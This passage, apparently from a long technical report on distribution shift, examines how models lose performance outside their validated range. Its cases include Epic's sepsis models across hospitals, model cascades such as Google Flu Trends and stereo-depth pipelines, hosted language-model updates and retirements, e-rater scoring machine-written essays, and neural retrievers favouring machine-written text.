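| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |

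On average, the deterioration and intensive care models kept their performance at new hospitals, and the readmission model nearly did. But individual results varied around these averages. For every model with more than one study, at least 93% of that variation reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. The deterioration model's lowest result, 0.63, came from 500 patients with COVID-19.

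Some of the pooled figures are also less reliable than one would expect from the number of patients. The end-of-life model scored 0.82 in a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or older. It scored 0.73 and 0.71 in two small studies of cancer patients, which lowered the pooled figure to 0.76 even though they included only about 1% of the patients. Random-effects pooling gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones when results differ this much. For sepsis, nine of the eleven results came from a single study of nine networked hospitals. The other two both came from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, so the pooled figure of 0.65 is based on about ten hospitals.

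### Version 2 and its thresholds

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each hospital also trains it on its own past patients' records. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

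Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after each had installed version 2 of the model. All four had tuned it locally. For each system, the researchers calculated the other measures at the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
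|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUROCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. Version 2 also beat version 1 at all four systems. Version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so even the older model did as well as Epic had claimed in at least one system.

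The difference in alert thresholds between hospitals is more troubling. A score of 30 is more than twice the score needed for an alert at Michigan, but it would not trigger one at Emory. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing in the software would indicate a problem. The score has the same name, data type and scale at every hospital. It is also not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

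Epic did state one limit on version 2's use. It advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless complete blood count results are available, because its own tests found those scores too variable. This is very close to the "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane inquiry wanted. The limit's effect still depends on the hospital, especially on how fast its laboratory works. It left 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan without a usable score before onset.

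### Base rates

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, even if the model performs equally well on sick and healthy patients. If p is the share of patients who develop sepsis,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

At Michigan's sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.83, and a sepsis rate of 4.1%, 410 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis and 246 of them would trigger an alert. Of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, 17% would also trigger one, which makes 1,630 false alarms. The positive predictive value would therefore be 13%, or 246 of 1,876 alerts.

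If a hospital with MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8% installed a model with the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would produce 108 correct alerts and 1,669 false ones, and its predictive value would fall to 6%. Staff would respond to almost as many alerts as at Michigan (1,777 compared with 1,876) but would find fewer than half as many cases.

This is pure label shift, because only the sepsis rate has changed. MetroHealth's actual predictive value was 20%, because its specificity was 0.96, not 0.83. Its patients differed from Michigan's in more than their sepsis rate. Half of its encounters lasted about five hours or less, so it was probably easy to tell that many of the patients without sepsis did not have it.

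These figures count each patient once, but nurses may get repeated alerts about the same person. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted individual scores instead, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning in the next 12 hours.

### Why the results differ

Patient mix explains part of the variation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the study of nine networked hospitals, version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. In Patel and colleagues' figures for those hospitals, the model's AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two with sepsis rates of about 12%, and 0.72 at the two with rates below 5%. This is a failure of range, because the hospitals used a model that had been tested on a different mix of patients. The researchers suggested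 that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

A change in patient mix can also lower the AUROC even when the model's scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Many of these patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis, such as a person with a sprained wrist, so excluding them makes the task harder. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also states which patients were included.

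A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues kept the patients and scores the same and changed only the criteria for counting a case. The AUROC was 0.94 with criteria based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 with the research definition used to train the model, and 0.85 with the definition that public health authorities use for surveillance. The differences come entirely from the labels, since no input had moved outside any range. The researchers also cite a validation of version 1 that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range. Differing definitions probably account for much of the dispute between Epic and Michigan, but nobody has measured how much by applying Epic's definition to the Michigan patients.

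Treatment orders are harder to classify. Version 1's roughly 50 inputs included medication orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When scores from after the first sign that clinicians were testing for sepsis or treating it were also excluded, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

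Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the data encoded, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model used a shortcut, like the skin-cancer model that relied on doctors' ink marks. This is mainly a failure of range, because the model did well on patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis, while hospitals want warnings about patients whom nobody suspects yet. Epic's labels helped hide this failure because they dated the onset of sepsis to the clinician's intervention.

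The figure of 0.47 probably understates version 1's performance a little, because early scores are based on less data. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score in the period, so cutting a record short leaves fewer chances of a high score.

Version 2 seems much less dependent on clinicians' orders. At the four systems in the 2026 study, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians had recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss, but in their study the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

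Care also changes over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered a version 1 alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020. The inputs had shifted, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts also became less accurate.

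The model can change the care patients receive, which affects its labels as well as its inputs. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the research definition uses those two orders to decide whether a patient had a suspected infection. A false alarm could therefore help get a patient recorded as a case, making the model look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after version 2 was introduced. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, warn that anyone who retrains a model on such records has to allow for this effect.

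### A sepsis model that transferred

Sendak and colleagues had in mind Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University in North Carolina trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.88 for Duke patients from the training period and 0.94 for later Duke patients.

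More detailed results in the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, show that the scores also kept roughly the same meaning. At a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, sensitivity was between 82% and 91% in all four departments. Positive predictive value was 18% to 20% in three of them. It was only 13% in the fourth, which had the highest AUROC but a sepsis rate of about 1%.

This success is limited evidence. The model's developers ran the test themselves, on old records from one health system. The test covered only the first 36 hours after patients arrived in an emergency department, and sepsis that begins early seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops later in the stay. The developers also used their own definition of sepsis, which ruled out any dispute over labels. Still, a model trained at one university hospital worked at four quite different sites five years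 later, so local training is not always necessary.

### Records and images

Sepsis models mostly use numbers such as temperature and heart rate, which mean the same thing everywhere. Other models use data that is recorded differently from place to place. Pew describes software that searched medical records for lung cancer patients with certain mutations. It worked well in Washington state but significantly less well in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer.

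In medical imaging, the equipment can change along with the patients, and a new type of camera alone made versions of D'Amour and colleagues' retinal model diverge. Many imaging models are also built on data from only a few places. Pew cites an analysis of 74 studies used to develop such models, most of which relied on data from only California, New York and Massachusetts, while 34 states contributed no data.

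### What local testing and tuning can repair

Before using a model, a hospital can run it silently, storing the scores without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months. Because no clinician saw an alert, the model could not influence treatment or the labels. A silent run lets a hospital measure the model's sensitivity, predictive value and number of alerts on its own patients. The hospital cannot work these out from the supplier's AUROC.

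The easiest repair is to choose a new threshold. This would deal with the spread from 14 to 37, because each hospital can find the score that gives the sensitivity it wants. Recalibration goes further by converting scores into probabilities that match the outcomes observed locally. Neither repair improves the AUROC, since both normally leave patients ranked in the same order.

Retraining can change how a model ranks patients by risk, which may be why version 2 did so well. But all four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned the model, and the study did not include an untuned version. Version 2 also uses a different type of algorithm from version 1, and Epic trained it on different labels, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to local tuning.

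Small hospitals may not have enough patients to retrain a model. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. Its two smallest hospitals together contributed 11,215 encounters to the silent run. At that rate, one of them alone would need nearly three years to reach Epic's minimum, and by then the oldest records might reflect a different pattern of care. Small hospitals can instead pool records with larger ones, as Mass General Brigham did, but the model is then fitted mostly to the larger hospitals' patients.

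Tuning also does little to offset a low base rate. At a sepsis rate of 1.8% and a sensitivity of 60%, a model would need a specificity of almost 99% for half of its alerts to be right, and the best of the four systems reached 96%. Tuning cannot settle what counts as sepsis either. A model trained on cases that clinicians tested and treated learns to find similar cases, and local data labelled the same way cannot show how many others it misses.

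Retraining gives each hospital a different model, so Emory's results are good evidence about Emory's version but only indirect evidence about the version another hospital trains on its own records.

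## How can one model push another outside its validated range?

A sepsis model receives data from unfamiliar patients when a new hospital buys it, but a component can also receive unfamiliar inputs while its users and surroundings stay the same. Many products are cascades, chains of separately trained models in which each takes the previous one's output. The upstream model largely determines what the downstream model receives, so a team that updates the upstream model can push the downstream one outside its validated range without changing the downstream model itself.

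In an invented example, a detector finds objects in street images and a classifier names them. On one set of images, the detector passes on 800 objects and the classifier names 95% of them correctly, or 760. The detector's supplier then releases a better version that finds 950. The extra 150 are small objects, which were rare in the classifier's test data, and the classifier is right about only 55% of them. The system now gives about 842 correct names and 108 wrong ones. It gives more correct names than before, but the share of wrong names has risen from 5% to about 11%.

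The extra objects produce 82.5 correct names and 67.5 wrong ones on average, so the update is harmful overall if the harm from a wrong name is more than about 1.2 times (82.5/67.5) the benefit of a correct one. The wrong names might be tolerable in a photo archive but not in a vehicle that reacts to every name. Neither supplier would notice this trade-off from its own tests, because the detector finds more objects than before and the classifier still scores 95% on its old test set.

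A stricter detector would have the opposite effect, raising the classifier's measured accuracy by passing on only the easy objects. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) notes that such selection effects also determine the data developers later use to train the downstream model, so the classifier's owners would have few hard examples for the next version.

### Changed scores and unknown users

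An upstream model can disrupt a downstream model by changing what its scores mean, even if it still passes on the same cases. Suppose a fraud model gives a group of payments a score of 0.9 when only 60% of them are fraudulent. A downstream model trained on these scores learns to treat 0.9 as a 60% risk. If the fraud model's supplier then corrects the calibration, the same payments get 0.6, which the downstream model may have learned to treat as a 30% risk. The new scores are more accurate and still lie between 0 and 1, so type and format checks still pass.

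Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem early, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They warned that correcting a miscalibrated input without notice can harm any model that has adapted to the error. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but add maintenance work later. One such shortcut is to pass along a prediction as a bare number, without stating which model produced it or how to use it.

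The supplier may not know whom to warn. A team often writes its model's predictions to a log, where engineers on another team pick them up and feed them into their own system. Sculley and colleagues call such systems undeclared consumers and recommend access restrictions to prevent them.

The paper also describes correction cascades. A team that needs a model for a slightly different problem may take an existing model and train a small second one to correct its output. Someone else may then add a third on top. Each added model learns to correct the errors of the one below it, so improving any one model can make the whole system worse, and the teams may end up unable to improve anything. They can avoid this by teaching the original model to handle both problems, or by building a separate model. The paper draws on experience inside Google and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

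### Google Flu Trends

An upstream system can also change the behaviour that produces the data. Google Flu Trends used how often people searched for certain terms to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually appeared about two weeks late. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

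Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to a 2014 article, *The Parable of Google Flu*. The article's preferred explanation is that Google had changed its search service. In June 2011 the company reported that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could lead people to make more flu-related searches without more of them being ill. Media coverage of a bad flu season might explain a few weeks of extra searches, but not two years. The search engineers were improving their product, but the flu model depended on search habits staying the same.

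The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors, but Google never published the 45 terms the model used. The model also had faults of its own. Its developers had chosen from 50 million search terms to fit 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched winter rather than flu, and the original version missed the out-of-season flu pandemic of 2009. Regular comparison with the CDC's figures would have reduced the errors whatever their cause. Google's estimates had a mean error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a forecast from older CDC reports and 0.232 for a combination of the two.

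### Why retraining the downstream model may not help

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that changing an upstream model can leave a system worse off even if the downstream model is retrained on the new outputs. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it reduces the upstream model's own test loss but increases the loss of some downstream model after retraining.

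To see how this can happen, let v be the upstream model and w the downstream one, and compare four values of the loss on the downstream task:

- L\* is the lowest loss that any system could achieve.
- L(v) is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve using v's output.
- L(v, H) is the lowest loss that a downstream model from the chosen family H, such as linear classifiers, could achieve using v's output.
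- L(v, w) is the loss of the model w that training actually produced.

The gap between the real system and the best possible one is then

L(v, w) − L\* = [L(v) − L\*] + [L(v, H) − L(v)] + [L(v, w) − L(v, H)].

Wu and colleagues call the three terms upstream error, downstream approximation error and downstream estimation error. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of them.

Upstream error grows when the new upstream model v discards something the downstream task needs. A model that separates cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, which ruins its output for a downstream model that identifies breeds. Approximation error grows when the new output requires a rule more complicated than any in the family H, such as a curve when H contains only straight lines. Estimation error grows when H contains a good rule but there is too little training data to find it.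 If the downstream model w has two upstream models, an update may also make one agree with the other on every case, and w then loses the information it got from their differences.

The researchers tested the idea on a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Its upstream model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity d, which is how far it shifts between the two images. The depth is z = C/d, where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. Hand-written code then converts the depths into a cloud of points, in which separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians.

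Wu and colleagues trained one disparity model to minimise depth errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second counted as the improvement because its average disparity error was lower (1.21 versus 1.28). They trained two detector designs on each model's output and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections.

| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
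|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The car detectors probably suffered from upstream error. Because z = C/d, a small disparity error Δd causes a depth error of about z²Δd/C, which is 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth therefore gives more weight to distant points. The improved model was trained without this weighting, so it was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were.

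That cannot explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier distant ones seem to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, scores with the improved disparity model rose from 30.53 to 34.20 for Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 for Frustum PointNet. Point-RCNN was then roughly back to its score before the update (34.42), while Frustum PointNet was about three points above its own.

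The figures have no error margins, so the fall of nearly seven points for pedestrians is more convincing than the losses of about one point for cars. Whether the update counts as an improvement also depends on the measure. The original model would probably have done better on depth error, and an integrator who had asked for that comparison might have rejected the update.

### Image reconstruction and diagnosis

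Hospitals already use chains in which one model's output feeds another. A CT or MRI scanner records raw measurements, software reconstructs an image from them, and a diagnostic model may then analyze the image. Manufacturers increasingly use learned models for the reconstruction.

Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, measured how the choice of reconstruction method affects a commercial nodule detector. They placed artificial nodules in a plastic chest, scanned it at six radiation doses and ran the detector on the images. At the highest dose, the detector found 84.5% of the nodules it was designed for, both with filtered back projection, an older method, and with a learned reconstruction model. At the lowest dose, it found 75% with the learned model, 71% and 73% with two other modern methods, and none with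 filtered back projection. Two radiologists, who knew where to look, could still see 62.5% of all the nodules in the lowest-dose images made with filtered back projection.

Unusually, the detector has stated input conditions. The researchers list image size, slice thickness, adult patients, no contrast agent, the type of reconstruction filter and the smallest nodules it targets. None of these conditions limits dose or noise, so images could apparently meet them all and still cause the detector to fail. The noise had kept the software from recognising the lungs, the only place it looks for nodules. False alarms also fell to almost zero, so the result looked like that of a healthy patient.

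Learned reconstruction was the helpful component in that experiment, and several other studies found similar benefits. Chen, Liu and Yang, in *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, found that seven learned denoisers improved the classification of solid lung nodules, though less dense nodules remained prone to errors that the denoising introduced. *Recovering Diagnostic Value* (2025) reports better classification of poor heart ultrasound images after learned enhancement. But in *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025), enhancing the images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 89%.

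The broadest test found little overall harm. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of reconstruction model with diagnostic models trained on original images. As noise increased, a standard measure of image quality fell by 26% for MRI and 9% for X-rays, while the diagnostic models' main scores changed by no more than about 3% and 1%, respectively. But the gap in error rates between men and women widened significantly in 8 of 36 combinations of X-ray finding and reconstruction model, and narrowed significantly in none. Both kinds of model were trained on the same public datasets, so this was an easier test than combining products from two suppliers.

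Reducing the noise in an image can also change what software measures from it. *Impact of AIR™ Recon DL on magnetic resonance imaging-based quantitative brain structure* compared conventional and deep-learning reconstructions of brain scans from 74 healthy adults. The deep-learning images had less noise, but software that measures the hippocampus, a region important for memory, gave volumes about 4% larger. If a hospital switched from conventional to deep-learning reconstruction between a patient's two scans, the increase could hide a real loss of that size.

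### Hosted language models

Many applications send text to a language model on a provider's servers and pass its reply to other software. The provider decides when to replace the model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a change affected Tursio, a product that turns questions into database searches and makes 33 model calls per question on average. Tursio passed all its regression tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting steps that the old one had inferred. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so prompts that had relied on the old model to fill gaps no longer worked. More explicit prompts raised the GPT-4.1 score to 100%. The comparison favoured the old model, because the developers had refined their prompts until that model passed the tests.

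Average scores can hide changes in behavior between model versions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. On a test of following precise instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average. But on 8.3% of the questions, its success rate was at least 20 points lower, a difference that random variation could not explain. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 when the scoring ignored surface formatting. A person reading the replies might hardly notice such a change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent results, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on routine tasks.

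Requirements missing from the prompt are especially vulnerable to model updates. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that compliance with 5.9% of these requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the rate for stated requirements. Developers also build correction cascades around language models. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), engineers describe safeguards that they added to compensate for a weak model and that then limited its stronger successor.

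Replacing a model can also go well. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the model in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month at Verint, a customer-service software company. Two candidates could not reliably produce the required XML format. Several others, still using the old prompt, gave more correct answers than the old model, and rewriting the prompt brought no clear further gain.

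### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is version pinning, which means keeping a fixed copy of the upstream model in use until someone has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend it, but note that the copy goes out of date and that somebody has to maintain several versions. Pinning would not have helped Google Flu Trends, since Google could hardly have stopped changing its search service to protect the flu model.

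A pinned version of a hosted model lasts only until the provider shuts it down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to public code on GitHub and estimated that developers made 82% of their migrations away from retired models after the shutdown date. Kim's coders classified only 40% of these late changes as repairs to working products, so not all the applications had broken. Longer notice seems to help, since about 14% of migrations were late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure by turning the error into an apparent answer, as when one application identified every breed as a golden retriever. Ariane's computer similarly read diagnostic data as flight data.

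Regression tests on the whole chain find problems that component tests miss, but they need many repetitions because a language model can give different answers to the same question. None of the 457 reliable changes that Xu and Wu found would have been statistically detectable from one answer per model. Tursio's developers wrote 110 questions for testing future models, and running each 50 times would take about 180,000 model calls per version. People also have to write and check the tests. Casey and colleagues had three assessors grade 146 answers by hand to find out how reliable their automatic scoring was.

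Retesting after a model change sometimes finds no clear difference. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) retested small programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot, using two to four model calls per task. After two switches to a larger model from the same provider, no program had clearly gone from helpful to harmful or the reverse. Tests also miss some faults. In an experiment with robot software, the checks in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) accepted all 18 good upgrades and stopped 18 of 24 faulty ones, leaving the other six to later trials and, if necessary, a return to the old version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that returning to an older model after a successful upgrade can break more than the upgrade did.

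Suppliers can reduce the problem through backward-compatible training, which trains the new model to make fewer errors on cases the old model got right. This may lower overall accuracy, and a supplier can count such errors only in its own data, which may not include the integrator's. An integrator could instead send the questions most at risk of these errors to the old model. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal, including the model's confidence, that identified those questions across all the tasks it tested. The integrator would also have to keep both models running.

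Joint retraining is the most thorough remedy because it adjusts the upstream model to suit the downstream one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a reconstruction model optimised this way for several diagnostic tasks. Wohlrapp and colleagues tried a limited version, adjusting the reconstruction model to reduce bias in a fixed diagnostic model, but it had little effect. Joint training is often impossible. Wu and colleagues point out that a cloud provider may own one of the models, that the training data may be in different data centres, and that an upstream model may serve hundreds of others with conflicting requirements. Where joint training is possible, the test evidence applies to the pair, so a hospital that replaced its reconstruction software would have to revalidate the diagnostic model.

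## What happens when a model validated on human inputs receives machine-made ones?

In the chains described so far, somebody chose to connect two models. A text-reading component can also receive a language model's output without anyone connecting the two, because the people who write its inputs have started using one. Developers tested many essay scorers, search engines and résumé screeners on human writing, but these systems now receive text that language models wrote or revised. This differs from model collapse, in which models get worse over successive generations of training on other models' output.

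Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text of n words, w_1 to w_n, and gives each word a probability p based on the words before it. The perplexity of the text is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) ).

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a random choice among 20 words. Perplexity depends on the language model used to measure it.

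*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,000 essays by ten language models with 200 human essays. All of them answered the same two questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. The human essays had much higher perplexity, contained more errors in punctuation and usage, and shared less wording with one another than essays by the same model did.

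A machine-written essay passes any check on type and format, and a test on human text alone does not measure the error rate on machine text, so neither detects a change in the source of the inputs.

### Essay scoring

Zhong and colleagues also had expert GRE raters score all 2,000 essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that a machine had written them. They then scored the essays with e-rater, the automated scoring program used for the GRE. Its developers calibrated e-rater on human essays, and on those essays it agrees well with human raters.

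E-rater's average score was higher than the raters' for all ten models. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the raters. The gap was between 0.3 and 0.8 points for nine of the models. For the weakest model, a 2023 version of Llama, e-rater's average was 4.04 and the raters' was 1.82. The raters gave 78% of that model's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or more.

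E-rater measures features such as grammar, organisation and word length. In human writing, these correlate with the quality of the argument, but language models can write almost faultless sentences with little content. For e-rater's features this is concept shift, because the same measurements should now receive a lower score. The GRE also uses human raters, but a school that relied on such a program alone would reward machine-written essays.

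### Source bias in search

A neural retriever is a search model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks passages by how well their embeddings match the query's. Source bias is a tendency to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain both human passages and machine-written versions of them. Their measure looks at the top five results and gives the result at rank i a weight of w_i = 1/log₂(1 + i), so the first result counts 1, the second 0.63 and the fifth 0.39. The score is

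ΔNDSR@5 = (Σ w_i over human results − Σ w_i over machine results) / Σ w_i.

The score runs from −1, when all five results are machine-written, to +1, when all five are human-written. If machine-written passages take the first two places and human-written passages take the other three, the score is −0.11.

Five of the retrievers were trained on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer each query. All 70 of their scores were negative, ranging from −0.010 to −0.340, and 61 were significantly negative. The other eight retrievers had mixed results. Contriever, which was trained without relevance labels, scored +0.280 on MS MARCO, a large labelled collection of queries and passages, but −0.273 on another dataset.

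Huang and colleagues then took three retrievers trained without labels and fine-tuned them on MS MARCO. On that dataset, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, nearly eliminating its strong preference for human text, and SimCSE's fell from +0.384 to −0.053. Of the 42 scores, 34 moved toward machine text. The other eight had started out negative and became less so, which means the researchers slightly overstate the result when they call the shift consistent. Fine-tuning therefore moved the retrievers toward a similar, mostly mild preference for machine text. Passage length does not explain this preference, which persisted when the researchers made the machine-written passages longer.

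If the two versions have the same meaning, either may serve a user equally well, but human authors lose readers. Users also lose out if the machine-written version contains errors, because a ranking that rewards fluent text does not penalise the errors.

### Three explanations for source bias

An early explanation for retrievers' bias toward machine-written text was that retrievers and language models have similar architectures. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) objects that nobody had shown how this similarity would produce the bias, and proposes that retrievers overrate passages with low perplexity. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the bias to the training labels. In MS MARCO, passages labelled relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn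 to treat predictable, specific text as relevant whatever the query, which favours machine-written text.

Shared architecture cannot fully explain the preference, because fine-tuning changed it while the architecture stayed the same. There is little evidence that perplexity alone explains it. Over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, perplexity's correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.033 and −0.021, so it accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Much of the variation presumably comes from topic, so a small correlation is unsurprising. The label explanation has better evidence from the embeddings, where the average difference between relevant and other passages points in a similar direction to the average difference between machine-written and human-written ones.

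In February 2026, a second team, Xion and Nejdl, tested these ideas in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They fine-tuned four retrievers on different data and tested them on two datasets, SciFact and NQ320K. They scored how well each retriever found the human-written and machine-written versions of the right passage. The table gives the difference between the two scores at rank 1 as a percentage of their average, and negative values mean the retriever favoured machine text.

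| Fine-tuning data | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, NQ320K | E5, SciFact | E5, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 | −37.7 | −17.2 |
| Human text from the test dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 | −10.0 | +43.7 |
| Machine rewrites of that text | −57.1 | −49.7 | −16.7 | −5.7 |

Fine-tuning on MS MARCO again reversed Contriever's preference. But after fine-tuning on human text from NQ320K, all four retrievers favoured human passages on that dataset, so whether training on relevance labels produces the bias depends on which texts are labelled. Xion and Nejdl leave open why MS MARCO and NQ320K have opposite effects. The NQ320K retrievers may partly have learned to recognise passages they had trained on.

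They also tested the perplexity explanation. They attached a word-predicting layer to each retriever and counted how often, of each passage's two versions, the one with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50%. For Contriever on SciFact, the figure was 42.2% before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards. The added layer came from BERT, an older language model, and may not have suited the fine-tuned retrievers, so these perplexities could be noisy. Still, the result is evidence against perplexity being the main cue. Low perplexity may accompany some other feature of machine text that retrievers respond to, and Huang and colleagues themselves treat it as only one example of such a feature.

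### How far the corrections work

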